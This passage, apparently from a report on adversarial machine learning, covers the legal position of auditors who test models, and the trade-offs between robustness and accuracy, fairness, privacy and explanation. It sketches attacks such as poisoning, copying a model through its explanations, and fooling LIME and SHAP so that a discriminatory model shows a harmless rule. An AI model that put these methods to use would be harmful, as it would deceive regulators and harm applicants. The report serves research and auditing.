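The article places a duty on the provider but does not make any of these acts an offence. The forger may be committing fraud under other laws, but a job applicant who hides a list of her real skills may have broken no law. The provider still has a legal reason to block what she does, and the same applies to an auditor.

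### The legal position of auditors

In the United States, auditors worry most about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. One provision forbids obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Another forbids damaging a computer by sending it code or commands. Prosecutors can bring charges under the Act, and companies can sue.

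*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) applied both provisions to a user's attacks on a paid online service. Courts disagreed at the time about whether a user who merely breaks a website's terms of service exceeds their access. The table gives the results under the narrower view, that a user exceeds their access only by getting past a technical barrier.

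| Attack | Unlawful access? | Unlawful damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | No | No |
| Membership inference | No | No |
| Model extraction | No | No |
| Poisoning | No | Yes |
| Tampering with a model while someone downloads it | Yes | Possibly |

In 2021 the Supreme Court largely adopted the narrower view in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had searched a database in exchange for money, and the Court held that he had not exceeded his access because he was entitled to use the database, even if not for that purpose. This made extraction and membership inference legally safer for auditors. But the Court left open whether a contract can also limit access, so terms of service may still matter.

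The table is not settled law either. Two years earlier, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) thought in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* that prosecutors could treat an altered picture of a cheque as code that damages a bank. Two of the four people who wrote that paper also worked on the later one.

Since May 2022, the Justice Department has told its lawyers to decline to prosecute "good-faith security research", as *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) notes. This policy does not stop a company from suing an auditor or closing their account. In *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, Xiao and Sellars (2025) consider the older legal risks better understood and in some respects much reduced, but they say anti-fraud laws are a further obstacle, because an auditor may need to deceive a lender, for instance by sending two invented applications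 that differ only in the applicant's name.

Siva Kumar and colleagues argued in 2020 that this kind of uncertainty may lead researchers to give up on a study, because they read terms of service, but does not stop criminals, who ignore the terms. A company can then mistake a lack of published flaws for security.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue researchers, or suspend their accounts, if they test systems in good faith and follow rules on reporting what they find. Developers could let an independent body decide who qualifies. The proposal concerns companies that offer generative AI, but a lender could make the same promises. It would not bind companies that refuse to join, and those may be the ones with the most to hide. Legislators could close this gap by protecting good-faith audits in law,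 whether or not the company agrees.

### Whom hardening protects

Hardening a system also protects other applicants. Suppose 100 equally good people apply for a job with ten interview places, and ten of them hide text in their CVs. The 90 honest applicants should get nine of the places. If the hidden text lifts five of the cheats to the top of the list, only five places remain for the other 95 people, and the honest applicants can expect fewer than five. If the employer removes the hidden text before ranking the CVs, they can expect nine again.

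A system that is easy to fool also does not favour people with little power. Kulynych and colleagues want people to have tools for resistance, but accept that those with the most knowledge and money are likely to have the most effective ones. In the pass mark example, the people who gained were those who could afford a good adviser.

This reply is strong where people compete for a loan, a job or a place at a conference, and the institution is entitled to choose among them. It is weaker for face recognition at a protest, because a protester who escapes identification takes nothing from anyone else. It is also weaker where the model is unfair and applicants have no other way to challenge it. For example, a newcomer wrongly refused by version A of the credit model gains little from that model's resistance to forged applications.

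A model cannot detect an auditor's motives, but the lender can give auditors permission. An independent body could hold a list of the accounts that approved auditors use to send invented applications, so that the lender does not mistake the auditors for forgers when its checks flag those applications. The staff who run the model must not see the list until the audit is over, or they could arrange better treatment for the auditors' applications.

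## What hardening does to accuracy, fairness, privacy and explanation

Hardening a model can affect people who never try to attack it. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to fool it, usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. It can also widen accuracy gaps between classes and make the model reveal more about its training data. Vassilev tells organisations that no AI system can maximise every property of trustworthiness at once, so they have to accept trade-offs. Researchers have proved some of these conflicts for particular kinds of data but have only measured others in particular models, and a better training method might remove those.

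### Accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple case in which no model can be both highly accurate and robust. Each input belongs to one of two equally common classes, +1 or −1. One strong feature matches the class 95 per cent of the time. Many weak features each equal the class times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

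Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. A single weak feature is right only about 51 per cent of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01. The mean of the average is then three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the average is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

If an adversary changes every feature by 0.06, or 2η, this barely affects the strong feature, which is either 1 or −1, but it moves the centre of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03. The average then gives the wrong class 99.9 per cent of the time. A model that uses only the strong feature is right 95 per cent of the time, with or without the attack.

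A more capable model cannot avoid this trade-off. When the strong feature disagrees with the weak ones, the cause in ordinary data is almost always a rare error in the strong feature, whereas under attack the adversary has usually reversed the weak ones. The two kinds of input look the same, so a model that gets more of the first kind right gets more of the second kind wrong. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a model with an error rate of δ on ordinary inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A model with 99 per cent accuracy can reach at most 19 per cent under attack, and one with 96 per cent at most 76. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the data distribution.

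Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image classes are far enough apart to allow both accuracy and robustness. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 54 brightness steps in at least one pixel value, while the adversary may change each value by at most 8. The other three datasets they measured were similarly separated, apart from a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

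If classes are at least 2r apart and the adversary moves an image by less than r, the altered image is still closer to its own class than to any other, so a classifier that picks the closest class is always right. But building it requires every image that could belong to each class, and a developer has only samples. The proof shows that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but not how to train one. Yang and colleagues blame current training methods, because robust models do much better on their training images than on new ones. Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed that gap.

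Both proofs are correct, and they don't conflict because they assume different data. In the example with weak features, noise makes the classes overlap. Loan records overlap too, because two applicants can submit identical forms even though only one will repay, so the reply about images does not apply to a credit model. That reply doesn't always hold for images either, since Bartoldson and colleagues found that small alterations sometimes changed what a CIFAR-10 picture showed.

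Recent measurements show that robust models still lose some accuracy on unaltered images. RobustBench's record CIFAR-10 model is 1.10 percentage points less accurate on these images than the leaderboard's ordinary model, and 5.82 points less accurate than the best ordinary model, which Bunzel points out reaches 99.50 per cent. If the best ordinary model fails on every attacked image, the robust model makes fewer errors overall only when attacks make up more than about 7 per cent of inputs. With the leaderboard's ordinary model, the same calculation gives 1.5 per cent.

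Part of that loss comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared only models with identical designs, adversarial training lowered accuracy by an average of 7.92 points on CIFAR-10, 13.96 on CIFAR-100 and 8.52 on ImageNet. One adversarially trained ImageNet model was 0.39 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, although the counterpart used an older training recipe.

Training for more robustness can lower accuracy on unaltered images by much more than it raises robust accuracy. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports that training a leading method against changes of 10 brightness steps instead of 8 raised robust accuracy from 50.72 to 50.91 per cent but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 82.09 to 77.57 per cent.

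### Fairness between classes

A hardened model's average loss of accuracy can hide much larger losses on some inputs. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) measured accuracy separately for each class of CIFAR-10. The dataset has the same number of images in each class, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the differences in accuracy between classes.

| Class | Accuracy with ordinary training | Accuracy with adversarial training | Robust accuracy with adversarial training |
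|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |

With ordinary training, robust accuracy was zero for all four classes. Adversarial training raised it to 65.7% for cars and 17.3% for cats, while lowering standard accuracy by 4.3 points for cars and 23.5 points for cats.

Xu and colleagues explain this with two classes, one more spread out than the other. In a simplified version with one number per input, the easy class centres on −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class on +2 with a standard deviation of 2. The boundary that gives the fewest errors is at −0.34. If an adversary can move every input by 1, the best boundary is at +0.24, closer to the hard class.

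| Error rate | Easy class | Hard class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boundary, no attack | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| Robust boundary, no attack | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.1% |
| Ordinary boundary, under attack | 25.5% | 25.1% | 25.3% |
| Robust boundary, under attack | 10.8% | 35.2% | 23.0% |

The easy inputs lie close together, so moving the boundary away from them prevents more errors on easy inputs than it adds on hard ones. In this example, the hard class does worse after hardening, even under attack. Xu and colleagues prove that, for data of this kind and without an attack, the best robust linear model makes more errors on the hard class and fewer on the easy class than the best ordinary linear model.

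Their repair checks each class during training, gives more weight to classes that fall behind, and trains against larger changes to those classes' images. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the worst class's error under attack from 82.7 to 69.5 per cent and its error without an attack from 33.8 to 26.8 per cent, but raised the average error without an attack from 15.5 to 17.0 per cent. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) reports significant gains from another repair, which considers both the classes a model gets wrong and the classes it wrongly chooses. *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still described the fairness of adversarially trained models as unsatisfying.

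### Fairness between groups of people

The CIFAR-10 results do not show that hardening the lender's model would harm newcomers. Those results are about classes, which are the answers a model can give, such as "cat" or "car". Newcomers and long-term residents are groups of people, not the lender's classes, which are "repaid" and "defaulted".

*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) tested groups of people directly. Its models predicted which of 45,222 people earned more than $50,000 a year, without using sex as an input. The attack could change six numerical details, such as age and working hours. The table gives the results for logistic regression. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on high earners and on everyone else. The gap is the share of men the model labelled high earners minus the same share for women.

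| Training | Balanced accuracy, no attack | Balanced accuracy, under attack | Gap, no attack | Gap, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.45% | 64.12% | 18.95 points | 23.85 points |
| Adversarial | 74.02% | 71.88% | 18.48 points | 19.18 points |
| Adversarial, with a limit on the gap | 69.14% | 67.30% | 9.13 points | 9.17 points |

Adversarial training largely stopped the attack from widening the gap, but it left the original gap almost unchanged. Adding a limit during training halved the gap and lowered accuracy by nearly five points.

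The limit also reversed a second gap. Among actual high earners, the adversarially trained model correctly identified men more often than women, by 17.3 percentage points. The limit lowered the men's rate by 15.8 points and raised the women's by 4.5, which put women ahead by 3.0. That lead is smaller than the variation between the three runs, but the women's lead reached 19.9 points under attack with the strictest limit.

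A lender can approve the same share of applicants from two groups and still treat creditworthy people in those groups unequally. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, 50 of them creditworthy. The lender approves 40 creditworthy applicants and 10 others from the first group, and 10 creditworthy applicants and 40 others from the second. It approves half of each group, but a creditworthy applicant has an 80 per cent chance of approval in the first group and a 20 per cent chance in the second.

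Robustness can sometimes make a model fairer. Tocchetti and colleagues mention research on whether robustness to word substitutions can have this effect in text classifiers. For example, if replacing a man's name with a woman's cannot change a classifier's output, it will treat two letters that differ only in that name the same way.

### Privacy

Adversarial training trains a model to give the same answer for every small change to each training image. Each image therefore influences the model more, and the stability often doesn't extend to new images. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) used this difference in stability for membership inference, which means working out whether a given image was in the training set. All six robust training methods tested in the paper increased this leakage.

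One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 96.08 per cent of its training images under attack, but only 46.61 per cent of new ones. An outsider could attack an image and guess that it was in the training data only if the model still classified it correctly. This method would be right for 96.08 per cent of the training images and 53.39 per cent of the others, or 74.7 per cent on average. Song and colleagues did slightly better by also using the model's confidence.

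| Dataset | Correct guesses, ordinary training | Correct guesses, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | 55.85% | 68.83% |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) | 57.12% | 64.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.43% | 75.67% |

Random guessing would be right half the time. All 38 people in the face dataset appear in both the training and the test pictures, so the attack revealed which photographs the developer had used, not which people. The accuracies are also averages, so they do not show how many records an outsider could identify with confidence.

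The leak comes from the difference between a model's robustness on training images and on new ones, which Yang and colleagues also blame for lost accuracy. A method that made models equally robust on both would give this attack much less to exploit. Training on millions of synthetic images, as the record CIFAR-10 model did, may help for the same reason, but a developer would have to measure the leakage to know. Differential privacy would guarantee a limit on the leakage but reduce accuracy further.

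### Explanations that reveal the model

Vassilev also lists explainability as conflicting with adversarial robustness. The two conflict when a model's owner gives explanations to outsiders, because someone trying to copy the model can use them. In another respect, they support each other. Tsipras and colleagues found that gradients, which show which pixels affect a model's answer most, match what people see in a picture better in robust image models than in ordinary ones.

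Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, studied explanations that consist of gradients, which state how much each input moves the score. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights. A rival needs 21 exact scores to work out the lender's model with twenty inputs. If each reply also includes the gradient, one reply is enough, because the gradient gives all twenty weights and subtracting their effects from the score leaves the constant.

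Explanations that reveal gradients also make larger models easier to copy, because a gradient contains one number for every input value and an ordinary answer contains far fewer. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, Milli and colleagues copied a network for handwritten digits to 95 per cent accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 ordinary ones. For two bigger image networks, gradients reduced the number of queries roughly tenfold.

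An applicant may find it more useful to hear what change would have got her the loan, such as owing 2,000 euros less. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. If it describes the smallest such change, it also gives someone copying the model a point on the border between approval and refusal. Finding one such point without an explanation takes about ten yes-or-no queries, so twenty explained refusals could replace 200 queries. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) analyses this kind of copying mathematically and proposes better strategies for it.

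The lender can reduce the risk while still informing applicants by giving explanations only to people whose identity it has checked, and by stating the main reasons in words instead of exact weights. Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires an explanation of the main elements of a decision, which probably does not mean every number in the formula. But vaguer reasons are less useful to an applicant who wants to know how much debt to pay off.

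### Explanations that hide discrimination

An explanation can also be false. LIME and SHAP, two widely used tools, explain a decision by altering the input many times and observing how the model's answer changes. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a dishonest model owner can make them produce false explanations.

Many of the tool's altered inputs are combinations that no real person would submit, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The owner can train a second model to recognise them. The system then applies a harmless rule to these inputs and a discriminatory one to real cases, so the tool reports only the harmless rule. A lender that deliberately refuses people from one ethnic group could produce explanations this way that mention only income and debt.

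In this attack, the owner is the adversary and uses the explanation to deceive the applicant and any regulator who relies on it. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence, but an owner who knows how it works can try to design around it, so like any defence it needs adaptive testing. An auditor can also avoid artificial inputs by sending pairs of realistic applications that differ only in the applicant's name. These would be much harder for the owner to tell from real cases.

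### What the proofs and tests cover

| Conflict | What researchers have proved | Where they have measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and accuracy | Unavoidable for one constructed kind of overlapping data, avoidable in principle for well-separated classes | Image models |
| Robustness and fairness between classes | Unavoidable for the best linear models when one of two bell-shaped classes is more spread out | Image models |
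| Robustness and fairness between groups | Equal shares do not guarantee equal treatment of qualified people | Two small models on one income dataset |
| Robustness and privacy | No proof that it is unavoidable | Image models with six kinds of robust training |
| Explanation and secrecy | Gradients reveal linear models and, under certain assumptions, two-layer networks | Image models |
| Explanation and honest disclosure | No general proof | Models of data about criminal defendants, among others |

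These results do not show how large the effects are in current language models. The 2025 and 2026 language model tests described earlier mostly measured usefulness, which fell very little with Anthropic's latest classifiers and much more with CaMeL. CaMeL restricts what the model may do and leaves its training unchanged, so the loss of usefulness has a different cause from the one Tsipras and colleagues described.

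One way of hardening current language models conflicts with explanation. Developers who hide or summarise a model's reasoning to stop others from copying the model also keep the full reasoning from ordinary users.

### Looking for Pareto improvements

Vassilev and colleagues apply Pareto optimality, an idea from economics, to such trade-offs. A model is Pareto optimal if no available alternative improves one property without making another worse. Before giving up some fairness or accuracy for robustness, a developer should therefore check whether another model would improve one of these properties without worsening the others.

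| Change | What improves | What gets worse | Pareto improvement on these measures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues' repair, on pictures of house numbers | Average error without attack, 9.4% to 7.7%; worst class's error under attack, 73.7% to 64.0% | Nothing measured | Yes |
| The same repair, on CIFAR-10 | Worst class's error under attack, 82.7% to 69.5% | Average error without attack, 15.5% to 17.0% | No |
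| Training against changes of 10 steps instead of 8 | Robust accuracy, 50.72% to 50.91% | Accuracy without attack, 82.09% to 77.57% | No |
| Rivas and Frank's limit with adversarial training, compared with ordinary training | Accuracy under attack, 64.12% to 67.30%; gap under attack, 23.85 to 9.17 points | Accuracy without attack, 76.45% to 69.14% | No |

Whether a result counts as a Pareto improvement depends on what the developer measures. Someone who looked only at results under attack would count the last row as one. Even the first row leaves out privacy. Song and colleagues name the size of the changes used in training as one influence on membership leakage. The repair enlarges those changes for some classes, so a developer would have to test for leakage before calling it an improvement overall.

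Giving a model new information can sometimes make it fairer without making it easier to fool, even when retraining cannot. Version A of the lender's credit model resists forgery but refuses 15 per cent of creditworthy newcomers because they lack long bank records. Suppose the lender adds rent payments, confirmed by landlords' banks. If refusals of creditworthy newcomers fall to 6 per cent, refusals of residents stay at 5 per cent and every forgery still fails, neither group in the test is worse off.

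Once no such improvement is left, the lender has to decide whose interests to put first. Vassilev leaves that decision to the organisation, which should weigh the system, its use and the business. The lender may well choose the model that costs it the least money, and the applicants who face the extra refusals have no say in the choice. If the lender reports error rates for each group alongside the model's robust accuracy, a regulator can at least see which groups are worse off.
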